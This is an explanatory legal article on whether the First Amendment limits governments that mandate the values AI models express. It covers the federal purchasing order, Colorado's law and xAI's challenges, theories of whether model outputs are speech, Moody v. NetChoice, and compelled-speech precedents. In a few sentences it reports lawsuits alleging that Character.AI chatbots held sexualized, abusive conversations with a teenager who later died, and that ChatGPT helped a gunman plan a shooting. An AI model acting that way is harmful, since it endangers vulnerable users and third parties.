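# Constitutional Limits on Governments Mandating the Values AI Models Express

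## How governments try to set an AI model's values, and the questions a court asks

A value mandate is a government measure that requires developers of AI models to make the models' outputs express or avoid certain views, values or ideological stances. An output is the text, image or other content that a model produces in reply to a user. Governments with very different politics have adopted value mandates, or measures that their opponents say are value mandates. In the United States, such measures raise questions under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech against the state.

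The federal government and Colorado have adopted AI rules with opposite political leanings. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that meet two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, and it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers of systems that play a part in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". It exempted efforts to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. In April 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state's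 attorney general. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the law would force developers to build Colorado's own opinions into their models, and calls those opinions a "State-enforced orthodoxy".

Colorado's law aimed to prevent discriminatory results and did not name an opinion that models had to express, but xAI argues that nobody could prevent those results without changing what Grok tells people. The federal order does name an ideology, but it only binds agencies as buyers, so a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore it. The R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, objects to both measures and finds Colorado's more troubling constitutionally because the state acted as a regulator. Colorado's law never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks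 before the original was due to start, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained. No court ruled on the original law while it stood, so xAI's complaint is only one party's account of it.

### Where values enter a model

The complaint usefully describes how a developer builds a language model, and its description is mostly uncontroversial. The developer first chooses the sources for a training corpus, a very large body of text. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word, and after each attempt the training process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. If the text runs "We saw the Golden Gate Bridge on our trip to San" and the model guesses "Jose", the adjustment makes "Francisco" more likely. A corpus in which one view predominates tends to make the model more likely to continue text with that view, even though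 nobody writes an opinion into the model at this stage.

The developer next fine-tunes the model, training it further to shape how it answers, including which values it expresses. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, so it must decide what counts as a good answer to a question such as whether the Supreme Court decided *Marbury v. Madison* correctly. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to one prompt, and human raters, or a second model trained on human ratings, rank them. The raters follow written rubrics that describe what to reward. On the same political subject, one company's rubric might favor bluntness while another's penalizes anything that sounds insensitive.

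xAI illustrates the effect with basketball. Suppose pretraining leaves a link of 0.6 between the Denver player Nikola Jokić and the word "basketball", and a link of 0.3 for his Oklahoma City rival Shai Gilgeous-Alexander. A developer who dislikes Denver could fine-tune on chosen examples until the second figure reached 0.9, and the model would then name Gilgeous-Alexander as the best player. Real models do not keep such a link in a single number. The example still gets the main thing right, which is that a fairly small set of chosen examples can reverse what the corpus made likely.

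Developers can also shape a model's answers without changing its weights, by using system prompts and output filters. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The published prompt for Grok 4.1 includes an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they are well substantiated. An output filter scans a finished answer before the user sees it and can block it or replace it with a refusal, for instance when it contains bomb-making instructions.

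A government can target any of these layers, but they differ in how easily outsiders can inspect them and how much they cost to change. A system prompt is plain text, and the White House order takes advantage of this by letting a vendor meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Agencies are to avoid asking for the weights where practicable. Training data and fine-tuning are harder to inspect, so regulators usually rely on documentation. Colorado's law would have required developers to document how they governed their training data and what they did about bias. In China, developers remove unwelcome material from the training data and maintain databases of sensitive keywords, so official policy affects models both in training and in use.

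The choice of layer also affects how heavy a legal burden looks. xAI contends that every technique for meeting Colorado's duty would mean altering the model's training data, internal architecture or fine-tuning, but its own list of techniques also includes rewriting the system prompt and adding guardrails to responses. If adding one line to a prompt would satisfy a law, the state can argue that the burden is small. But the prompt is also where a developer states its wishes in ordinary English, so a government that dictates a line of it comes very close to dictating the developer's own speech. Prompt requirements may therefore be the hardest to defend in court, even though they are the easiest to meet.

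A model's outputs are a poor guide to its values. As evidence of rival companies' leanings, xAI's complaint cites a prompt that asked whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for the car. Every model in the comparison except Grok answered "Walk", and xAI infers "some form of eco-bias". A simpler explanation is that the other models failed to account for the need to bring the car. An official who policed values by reading answers would repeatedly have to work out whether an answer reflected a value or a mistake.

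### The forms a measure can take

The simplest method is a direct order about outputs. Minnesota has one, though it concerns a harm rather than an ideology. Since August 1, 2026, the state has banned AI "nudification", the generation of realistic intimate body parts that were not in the original image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged the ban as overbroad and content-based. According to the litigation tracker AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, 2026, and xAI appealed. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, so the ruling is weak evidence about whether such bans satisfy the First Amendment.

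A duty to disclose requires the developer to publish information about the model without regulating the model's outputs. California has such a law for generative AI, and xAI's challenge to it reached the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, has filed a brief supporting the law. The Institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to rules that give users accurate information about commercial products.

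A law can impose a duty to prevent a harm and let the company decide how. Colorado's 2024 law took this form, but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that its replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Laws of this kind are the hardest to classify because a developer can often comply only by changing what the model tells people, yet the legislature can truthfully say it never prescribed a message.

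A government can influence vendors through its spending by setting conditions on the models it buys. The federal order requires new contracts for language models to include the two principles. A vendor that does not comply, and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

Governments can also try to set a model's values by punishing companies, or threatening to, under a general law that never mentions AI. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, requested comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC (2026) reasons that users expect objectivity and accuracy, so a company that distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends may be deceiving them, which federal law already forbids. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of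 consumer law*, reported that the agency's theory extends to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. They also reported that the agency thought complying with Colorado's law, which the state had replaced in May, could itself be a violation. The proposal is also in tension with the 2025 order, in which the president wrote that the federal government should be slow to regulate how models sold to private customers work.

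The last method is the informal demand, which an official makes without any legal text. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that when Trump signed the purchasing order, he urged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". That is a mild example because he attached no threat. The same words would be more serious coming from an official who was deciding whether to investigate a company.

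A single measure often combines several forms. Colorado's law imposed a duty of care, required disclosures to customers, the public and the attorney general, and set penalties of $20,000 per violation. A challenger can attack each part separately, and a court can strike down one and keep another.

### The constitutional ground rules

The First Amendment restrains governments. Its text mentions only Congress, but the Fourteenth Amendment extends it to the states. It does not restrain private companies, with narrow exceptions, chiefly where the government compels a company's act or takes part in it. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that it did not bind a private operator of public-access television channels, even though the city had chosen the operator. So a user who finds a chatbot slanted usually has no First Amendment claim against the developer,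 but the developer may well have one against a state that orders it to change the slant.

How closely a court examines a law depends largely on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the subject or message of speech. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court treated a town's sign code as content-based because it set different limits for political, ideological and directional signs. xAI similarly argues that Colorado's duty of care was content-based because it applied when Grok's output was used in decisions about jobs, credit or housing, but not when Grok wrote code or discussed protein folding. Colorado could reply that the duty depended on how someone used an output, regardless of its subject. xAI adds that the attorney general would have had to examine the content of outputs to find a violation. That argument is weaker since *City of Austin v.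 Reagan National Advertising* (2022), where the Court refused to treat a rule as content-based merely because an official must read a sign to apply it.

A viewpoint-based rule is a content-based rule that favors one side of a question, and courts almost never uphold one that restricts private speech. The standard example is *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). The city had banned symbols, such as burning crosses, that provoke anger based on race, religion or similar grounds. The Court accepted that a city may ban fighting words in general, but held that it may not ban only those that express views it dislikes. xAI says that Colorado's exemption for diversity efforts has the same flaw because it allowed unequal treatment in only one direction. But the law's definition covered only differential treatment or impact that was "unlawful". The federal order raises a similar problem because its rule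 against partisan slant is worded neutrally, but the only dogma it names belongs to one political side.

Content-based rules ordinarily face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few rules survive this test. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state could not prove that the games harmed children. The law was underinclusive because it did not cover equally violent cartoons, and overinclusive because it barred sales to children whose parents had no objection. The industry's own rating system also achieved much of the state's aim with less restriction.

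Rules that burden speech without regard to its content face intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than needed. Governments sometimes win under this test and sometimes lose. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that required the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or have it barred from the United States, because Congress wanted to keep the data of about 170 million American users from China. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Court struck down a ban on registered sex offenders' use of social media because it restricted far too much lawful speech. Which test applies to a value mandate will therefore often decide the case.

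A challenger must also choose how much of the law to attack. A facial challenge targets the whole law, and an as-applied challenge targets its use against a particular party or activity. Facial challenges are hard to win. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media platforms moderate posts, the challengers had to show that the laws' unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had focused mainly on feeds like Facebook's and had not considered the laws' effects on services such as direct messaging. An AI law can easily cover both a chatbot that discusses politics and a program that scores loan applications. The chatbot's developer has a much stronger speech claim, but in a facial challenge it would also have to address how the law applies to the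 loan program. xAI asked the court to declare Colorado's whole statute unconstitutional but to forbid enforcement only against xAI.

### The order of the questions

A court first asks whether the measure regulates speech and, if so, whose speech it is. The model's outputs might be the developer's speech. Even if they are nobody's speech, the public has its own right to receive information, known as the listeners' right. If the measure regulates only conduct, such as whom a company hires, most of the First Amendment analysis does not apply.

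If a court finds that there is speech, it next asks whether the state compels that speech by forcing a company to utter or carry a message, or by overriding the company's editorial judgment about what to include and leave out. The court may treat a duty to publish facts about a product more leniently than a duty to take a side. Only after this step does it weigh the state's justification, under whichever level of scrutiny applies. A rule with a strong justification, such as preventing discrimination in lending, can still fail if a narrower one would have achieved the same goal.

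Due process separately requires laws to be clear. A law must give fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave enforcement to officials' personal preferences. xAI complains that Colorado never adequately defined "historical discrimination", and a vendor might make the same complaint about "ideological dogmas".

Courts ask different questions when a government buys from a company or pressures it informally instead of regulating it. As a buyer, a government may choose what it pays for, and it may express its own opinions, but it may not use a contract to control what a company says outside the contracted work. When officials press a company without a statute or contract behind them, a court asks whether they persuaded or coerced it.

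## Whether a model's outputs are protected speech, and whose

A model has no First Amendment rights. In *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), the owners of a talking cat objected to paying for a business license, and a federal appeals court remarked that the cat was not a person under the Bill of Rights. Some scholars think a sufficiently advanced AI could one day qualify for such rights. Under present law, though, anyone who challenges a value mandate must identify a human being whose freedom it restricts, or a company that stands in for human beings.

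Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, identified three human interests that could each bring a model's outputs under the First Amendment. The developer may be speaking through the model, the user may be using it as a tool to speak, or the user may have a right to hear its output regardless of who or what composed it. They thought the listener's right was the strongest ground and were least sure about the developer's speech.

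### The grounds for protection

A court can treat outputs as the developer's speech only if it accepts that the developer's choices shape them and that a company can speak through a process without composing each sentence. Developers shape outputs by picking the training sources and deciding which answers to reward. On the second point, Volokh and colleagues compare the developer to a publisher who founds a newspaper, hires reporters and sets procedures to get reliable articles. The Supreme Court already protects the speech of corporations, so it should not matter that the developer is a technology company.

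Volokh and colleagues concede that this argument may protect too much. A company also influences its speech when it fires an employee or saves money that it later spends on advertising, and nobody thinks the First Amendment protects all of that. The people at an AI company have not written most of the model's text and will never see it. The legal scholar Dan Burk compares such text to the sound in a seashell, which a listener may find meaningful although nobody meant anything by it. Volokh and colleagues reply that models differ from seashells because developers build them to produce text that people understand. They expect the developer's claim to grow stronger as people put more deliberate work into the views a model expresses, and they admit that courts would struggle to decide how much work is enough.

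A user's right to create speech with a tool does not depend on whether the tool's developer is also speaking. Several federal appeals courts have held that people may film police officers in public. The courts protected the filming because it produces material for later speech, even though the person filming is not yet communicating with anyone. A user who asks a model to draft a letter to the editor, or to summarize research before writing one, has a similar claim. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, likewise treats a restriction's effect on human speakers, listeners or readers as the constitutional problem. The right to create applies only when the user is making something, and a person who asks a chatbot about abortion law out of curiosity is only listening.

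The listeners' right rests on the premise that the First Amendment protects communication partly for the sake of the audience, so the audience can have a claim even when the source has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, not those of the foreign governments that sent the mail. Volokh and colleagues add that courts have said the dead have no constitutional rights, yet no state could ban Aristotle's works on that basis. They argue that a state law restricting AI outputs that criticize the government or discuss climate change would harm readers in the same way.

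*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold 2026), an essay by a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, adds *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protected a man's right to keep obscene films at home. *Stanley* is a useful precedent for AI because the viewer had a right that the films' distributor lacked, since obscenity has no First Amendment protection.

A listener can claim a right to receive only speech, and a court might decide that a model's text isn't speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares the text to the crash of a falling tree, which isn't speech even if somebody hears it. It argues that speech requires a person who intended to communicate, but accepts that a human message is still protected when a person amplifies it through a model. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) disagrees, warning that denying protection would "excise human agency from an emergent communicative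 environment".

### Salib's argument that nobody is communicating

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) is the fullest attack on all three grounds. Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, is concerned with laws against outputs that would help someone make a chemical weapon or attack a power grid. He argues that if outputs are fully protected speech, these laws would have to pass constitutional tests that the most effective ones might fail.

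Salib's main premise is that protected speech requires a communication from someone with First Amendment rights. Video games pass this test. The creator of *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border agent for a totalitarian state, built the game to convey something about totalitarianism. If the game generated random scenes praising the regime, the creator would have failed. A developer of a general-purpose model aims instead to build a system that can produce text about almost anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which its engineers probably had no opinion. Anthropic's Claude told Salib that its favorite Beatle was Paul, and the company would have no reason to fix the model even if everybody there preferred George.

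Salib adds that nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and nobody can predict its answer to a new prompt with much precision. A language model would therefore be an expensive and unreliable way for a developer to deliver one message.

Salib treats the user as the other party to a conversation with the model. At his request, GPT-4 wrote a haiku about fettuccine alfredo that mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. Nobody would say that Salib had made a mistake about the recipe. If he had read the poem and posted it online, he would have adopted it as his own speech, but a law about what the model may generate applies before a user can do that. The company also cannot claim more speech rights than the people in it have. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an American organization's foreign affiliates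 had no First Amendment rights, since foreign citizens abroad have none.

Salib would give outputs some First Amendment protection. He compares a model to a foreigner abroad, who has no constitutional rights but whom Americans may want to hear. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak, and the government refused him a visa. The Supreme Court recognized the professors' interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate and genuine reason. Salib would apply about the same standard to rules on AI outputs, but intermediate scrutiny where people use a model as a writing tool.

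Sunstein thinks *Kleindienst* was really about immigration, where courts give the government unusual freedom. Salib answers with two other cases. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the Court stopped the deportation of a foreign union organizer who was already in the United States and therefore had speech rights. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), it let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. These cases only partly answer Sunstein, because courts also defer heavily to prison officials. Neither *Kleindienst* nor *Pell* shows how much weight a listener's interest carries when the government regulates ordinary life. *Lamont* comes closer, and the listener won. Salib reads it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves to the state. That was part of the problem, but it does not explain why the Court spoke of the addressee's rights.

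A value mandate could fail even under Salib's lenient standard. He notes that the Court has often allowed viewpoint-based limits on access to information if they were not "narrowly partisan or political", a phrase from a 1982 case about books in school libraries. A ban on instructions for making nerve gas easily meets that condition, but a rule that a chatbot may not defend diversity programs, or may not criticize them, would be much less likely to meet it.

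### Austin and Levy's argument that a speaker must know what is being said

Austin and Levy (2025) argue in *Speech Certainty* that something counts as speech only if the speaker can identify it with certainty when speaking. Speakers may choose their words badly or be misunderstood, but they know which words they chose. They say courts never had to state this requirement because all earlier speech met it.

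They explain the principle with three imaginary social networks:

- On MeatUp, the programmer hates vegetables and writes a rule that blocks any post containing the word "eggplant". She knows that the word will never appear, so the feed is her speech.
- On PlumsUp, which is for pictures of plums, the programmer publishes any photo that is at least 70% purple. Such a photo has only a 78% chance of showing a plum, so some eggplants and lilacs get through. The feed is still her speech because the program carries out exactly the rule she wrote.
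- On PlumGPT, the programmer trains a model to recognize plums, and it succeeds 88% of the time. This feed is not her speech. Gradient descent, the mathematical procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, arrived at the rule, and she can neither state the rule nor fully explain it.

The more accurate plum detector therefore gets less protection than the cruder one. Austin and Levy accept this because their test depends on who wrote the rule, not on how well it works. But the PlumsUp programmer doesn't know which pictures will appear either; she knows only the instruction she gave. A developer might say that it, too, knows the instructions it gives in training. Austin and Levy would have to reply that training instructions influence a model's outputs without determining them. That difference is real, but it is less clear that it matters under the Constitution.

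Nobody doubts that a newspaper has speech rights, even though its owner cannot fully explain an editor's judgment. A good reply for Austin and Levy would be that the editor is a person who knows what she is printing, while no person knows what a model is outputting as it answers a question.

Their argument is also meant to defeat the listeners' right. They reason that if the government cut down a forest, an environmental group could not sue over the lost sound of wind in the trees, because wind is not speech. They treat machine-learning output the same way, though they admit that it is "a much closer question". The comparison is strained, because a chatbot's explanation of a tax proposal makes claims that a listener could believe, check or vote on, and wind does not. *Lamont* and *Stanley* don't settle whether listeners have a right to machine output, because people wrote the propaganda and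 made the films in those cases.

Austin and Levy confine their analysis to supervised learning by gradient descent, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and they apply it to programs that sort other people's posts, whereas chatbots compose text. Most of their reasoning would also apply to chatbots, since developers train language models by gradient descent too, and many chatbots add some randomness when they choose each word. But a court that accepted the theory would also have to accept its effect on social media, where platforms rely on machine learning to rank and remove posts. Governments could then regulate nearly all of that sorting without meeting any First Amendment objection. Austin and Levy call this consequence "jarring" but defend it because it returns the question to democratic politics. Francesca Procaccini and Wendy Tam argue instead that the First Amendment does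 cover algorithms that craft content, in an article described in Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*.

### A model trained on a written statement of values

The analysis under both theories changes when a developer has written down the values it wants a model to express. In 2022, Anthropic researchers published a method called Constitutional AI for training a model on such values. The developer writes a list of principles in ordinary English. The model drafts answers, criticizes them against the principles and rewrites them, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and those choices guide a further round of training. Volokh and colleagues cite this method when they suggest that a model carefully crafted by people may be "a conduit for those people's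 ideas".

Suppose a developer writes a document instructing its model to treat the suffering of farm animals as morally important. A user asks whether factory farming is wrong, and the model answers with three paragraphs that favor the view in that document. Nobody at the company has read them. The state then passes a law requiring chatbots to treat the question as morally neutral.

Salib discusses a similar case, a model trained to share its developer's Buddhist values. He argues that such a model still produces text about the weather, the Beatles and the history of the Yucatán, so any message the developer intended is lost among unrelated outputs. He compares the developer to a mother who teaches her child to be kind. If the child then says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother has not said that she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom she may dislike.

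The point about noise is persuasive against a general claim that every output is the developer's speech, but it gives much less support to a state defending a value mandate. The farming law applies only to the answers that the developer's written view affects most, not to those about the weather or the Beatles. The comparison with parents also overlooks that a child silenced by the state could sue, whereas a model cannot. And a law that tells a developer which values to train into a model is closer to an order telling the mother what to teach. Salib leaves room for this objection by accepting that fine-tuning a model, or rating its answers, might be expressive in itself, although he would rather compare a rater to a factory worker who rejects a faulty brake shoe.

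On Austin and Levy's theory, the three paragraphs would not be the farming developer's speech, because the company wrote the principles but not the weights that produced the paragraphs, and it could not have known what they would contain. Austin and Levy also deny that surrounding words can turn an output into speech. Even if a platform called itself OnlyPlums and published a long page in praise of plums, its machine-sorted feed would not be speech. But the document containing the principles is the developer's speech even on this theory, because people wrote it knowing what it said. A state would therefore be regulating the developer's speech if it ordered the company to delete the sentence about farm animals, but not if it regulated only the model's answers.

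A value mandate becomes harder to defend the more it regulates the text that guides a model rather than the model's answers, whichever theory a court prefers.

### What *Moody* left open

The Supreme Court has not decided a case about generative AI, but it addressed a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned Florida's and Texas's social media laws (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024). It concluded, on the record before it, that choices about what appears in Facebook's News Feed and on YouTube's homepage are protected expression, even though algorithms carry out most of those choices. The majority stressed that the platforms had published detailed standards about the content they disfavor and written algorithms to apply them.

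Part of the opinion also bears on Salib's argument about breadth. Texas argued that platforms were not expressing anything because they carry nearly everything users submit. The Court disagreed, reasoning that excluding a few categories of content is as much an editorial choice as including only a few. A developer could make the same argument about a model that will discuss almost any subject but refuses to praise terrorism. The analogy is imperfect because a platform selects among posts people have written, while a model composes its own text.

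In a footnote, the majority wrote that it was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", which give people whatever they appear to want without applying any independent standard of content. It did not say that such feeds lack protection. But according to Harvard's JOLT Digest, lower courts cited the footnote when they refused to dismiss the District of Columbia's suit against Meta and New York's suit against TikTok.

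The footnote makes the reason for a model's behavior important. A model trained to follow a written set of values resembles the feeds that the Court protected, while a companion chatbot tuned only to keep users talking looks more like the feeds in the footnote. A developer that says its model has no values and merely gives people what they ask for may therefore weaken its speech claim.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a separate opinion, quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's post *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. She first supposed that people at a platform decide to remove posts backing a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them. In her view, the First Amendment protects that decision even if no person reviews each deletion, because the algorithm implements what human beings chose. She then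 supposed that the owners simply ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a language model works out what is hateful.

Barrett did not answer the question, and a concurring opinion does not bind lower courts. But she was one of only five justices who joined the majority opinion in full, so its discussion of the feeds needed her vote for a majority (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others, raised similar doubts about decisions that even an algorithm's programmers cannot explain.

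A written statement of values falls between Barrett's two examples. A company that tells a model only to "be fair" has left nearly all the judgment to the model. Another that writes forty pages on how to handle abortion, immigration and religion, with worked examples, has made many of the choices itself. Barrett's reasoning suggests that the second company has the better claim to First Amendment protection, but she did not say how much detail would be enough.

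### *Garcia* and the injury suits

The best-known ruling on chatbots came from a suit that Megan Garcia brought after her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide. He had spent months talking with chatbots on Character.AI, a service on which users create and converse with fictional characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, with claims including wrongful death, negligence and deceptive trade practices. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*, she alleged that sexualized and abusive conversations led to his anxiety, depression and death.

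Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case mainly on the basis of its users' rights, arguing that the First Amendment protects listeners' right to receive speech "regardless of its source". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, described this as an interesting choice, since the company could have led with its own right to publish.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the suit go forward. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reported that she found Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". But she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its product to video games and other protected media, and she found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

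The judge declined to decide whether a large language model's outputs are speech at the motion-to-dismiss stage, when a court has little evidence about how a product works, and left the company free to raise the question again. Courthouse News went beyond her words when it reported that she had said large language models are not speech. Because she left the question open, the order is weak authority for a state that wants to regulate outputs, but it does show that a developer cannot expect a judge to assume that outputs are speech.

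Critics thought the answer should have been obvious. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling's possible implication surprising and unfortunate. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, faults the judge for a cursory analysis and explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The parties reached a settlement, which Barthold mentions in his April 2026 essay, so no appeal resolved the question.

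OpenAI has since invoked the First Amendment in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she told a federal court the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, published on July 2, 2026, described the case as still in its early stages and said courts had given no definitive guidance.

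Any decision in these suits will need careful reading before anyone applies it to a value mandate. The plaintiffs seek damages for a death under general negligence and product safety rules, and a judge can let such a claim proceed because of how a company designed its service, without deciding whether the chatbot's outputs are speech. A judge can also find that outputs are speech and still allow a claim, since the First Amendment does not protect every use of words. Barthold fears that a court will instead deny that outputs are speech so that a sympathetic plaintiff can win. The same reasoning would let a state order chatbots to stay silent about Gaza or to treat DEI as a toxic ideology.

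### Why the ground matters

If outputs are the developer's speech, the developer can challenge a value mandate in its own name, as xAI did in Colorado. Even if they are not, a mandate may still violate the rights of the people who would have read the answers. A law that forbids chatbots to criticize the governor deprives users of that criticism whether or not anyone at the company believes it. The listeners' right can defeat a value mandate even if Salib is correct that outputs are not the developer's speech, but not if Austin and Levy are correct that they are not speech at all.

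Listeners can sometimes sue for themselves. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers rather than pharmacists challenged a ban on advertising drug prices and won. But federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete personal injury. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that wanting to hear what others might say on social media was not enough, and it required a specific connection between the listener and the speaker. Someone who consults a chatbot every day about politics, and who can show that a new law changed its answers, has a better case than someone who objects to the law in general. Even that user may have trouble showing a connection to a speaker, because it is unclear whether a chatbot's answers have a speaker.

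A developer can also sue on its users' behalf, since courts have long let sellers defend their customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a beer vendor successfully challenged an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for young men than for young women. Judge Conway's ruling that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights fits that tradition, and it may prove the most useful part of the order for AI companies. But it helps users only if the developer is willing to challenge the regulation. A developer that would rather satisfy the regulator can quietly change its model, and users may never learn that the answers are different.

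The listeners' right is also weaker against a law that orders a model to add something. Banning a view takes information away from users, but a state that requires chatbots to present both sides can argue that users gain information. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court cited the rights of viewers and listeners when it upheld rules requiring broadcasters to cover public issues fairly. The Court has since resisted extending that decision beyond radio and television. In *Moody* it also rejected Texas's interest in better-balanced feeds, but on the ground that a state may not adjust private parties' speech to suit its own idea of balance. To use that reasoning against a law requiring neutrality, a developer has to show that the model's outputs, or at least the choices behind them, are the developer's own expression.

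## Whether a rule forces a developer to express the state's view

Even if a court accepts that a model's outputs, or the choices behind them, are the developer's own speech, the developer must also show that the state is compelling that speech. The Supreme Court has decided compelled-speech cases since the 1940s, but none of the main ones involves AI. Both sides in a dispute over a value mandate would therefore argue from cases about flag salutes, newspapers, parades and shopping malls.

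### Cases the state lost

The rule against forced affirmation comes from *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). West Virginia expelled public-school pupils who refused to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance, including Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbade it. The Court held that no official may decide what is orthodox in matters of opinion and make citizens profess it. The state lost even though the war made its interest in national unity about as strong as it could be.

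*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) extended the rule from saying a message to displaying one. New Hampshire's license plates carried the motto "Live Free or Die", and George Maynard taped over it on his. The Court held that the state could not use his car to spread its ideology, even though few drivers would have taken the motto for his own opinion. It also held that the state's interest in spreading an ideology, however popular, could not outweigh his right to refuse. A law that requires a model to endorse a doctrine will often have no purpose except to spread that doctrine.

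In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that had attacked them. The newspaper did not have to agree with the reply, but it lost control over what it printed, and the Court regarded that control as part of the newspaper's speech. Supporters of the law argued that a few media companies had become powerful enough to manipulate public opinion. The Court discussed this argument at length and with some sympathy, but did not accept it as a justification. It also worried that editors would avoid controversy if criticizing a candidate meant giving up space.

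The Court applied the same reasoning outside the press in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986). A California utility put a newsletter with its views on energy policy in its billing envelopes, and the state ordered it to include a consumer group's material as well. The Court ruled for the utility even though the group had to state that its views were not the utility's.

*Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) established that someone who compiles other people's speech can be a speaker even if their standards for including it are very loose. The organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade accepted almost everyone who applied but refused a gay and lesbian group that wanted to march under its own banner. Massachusetts tried to make them admit the group. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the organizers because every marching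 unit affects what a parade expresses.

In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), Lorie Smith, a Colorado designer, wanted to sell custom wedding websites but not for same-sex weddings, and she sued before the state could apply its anti-discrimination law to her. The Court held that Colorado could not force her to create an expressive work with a message she rejected, even though she was selling it. Doğa Özden, writing as a Cornell law student in the post *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, points out that the decision is limited in an important way because the two sides had already agreed that Smith's websites were expressive, so the Court never had to say what makes a commercial product expressive. A state is unlikely to agree that a language model is expressive.

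### Cases the state won

In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), the Court upheld California's requirement that a shopping mall let members of the public hand out leaflets and collect signatures on its property. The owner did not claim that the mall expressed anything, and he did not object to what the leaflets said.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) concerned law schools that wanted to keep military recruiters off campus because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress required the schools to give the military the same access as other employers, or their universities would lose federal money. The Court ruled unanimously for the government, reasoning that a school is not speaking when it hosts job interviews. The schools also had to send notices of the recruiters' visits, but the Court considered stating a time and place very different from a compelled pledge.

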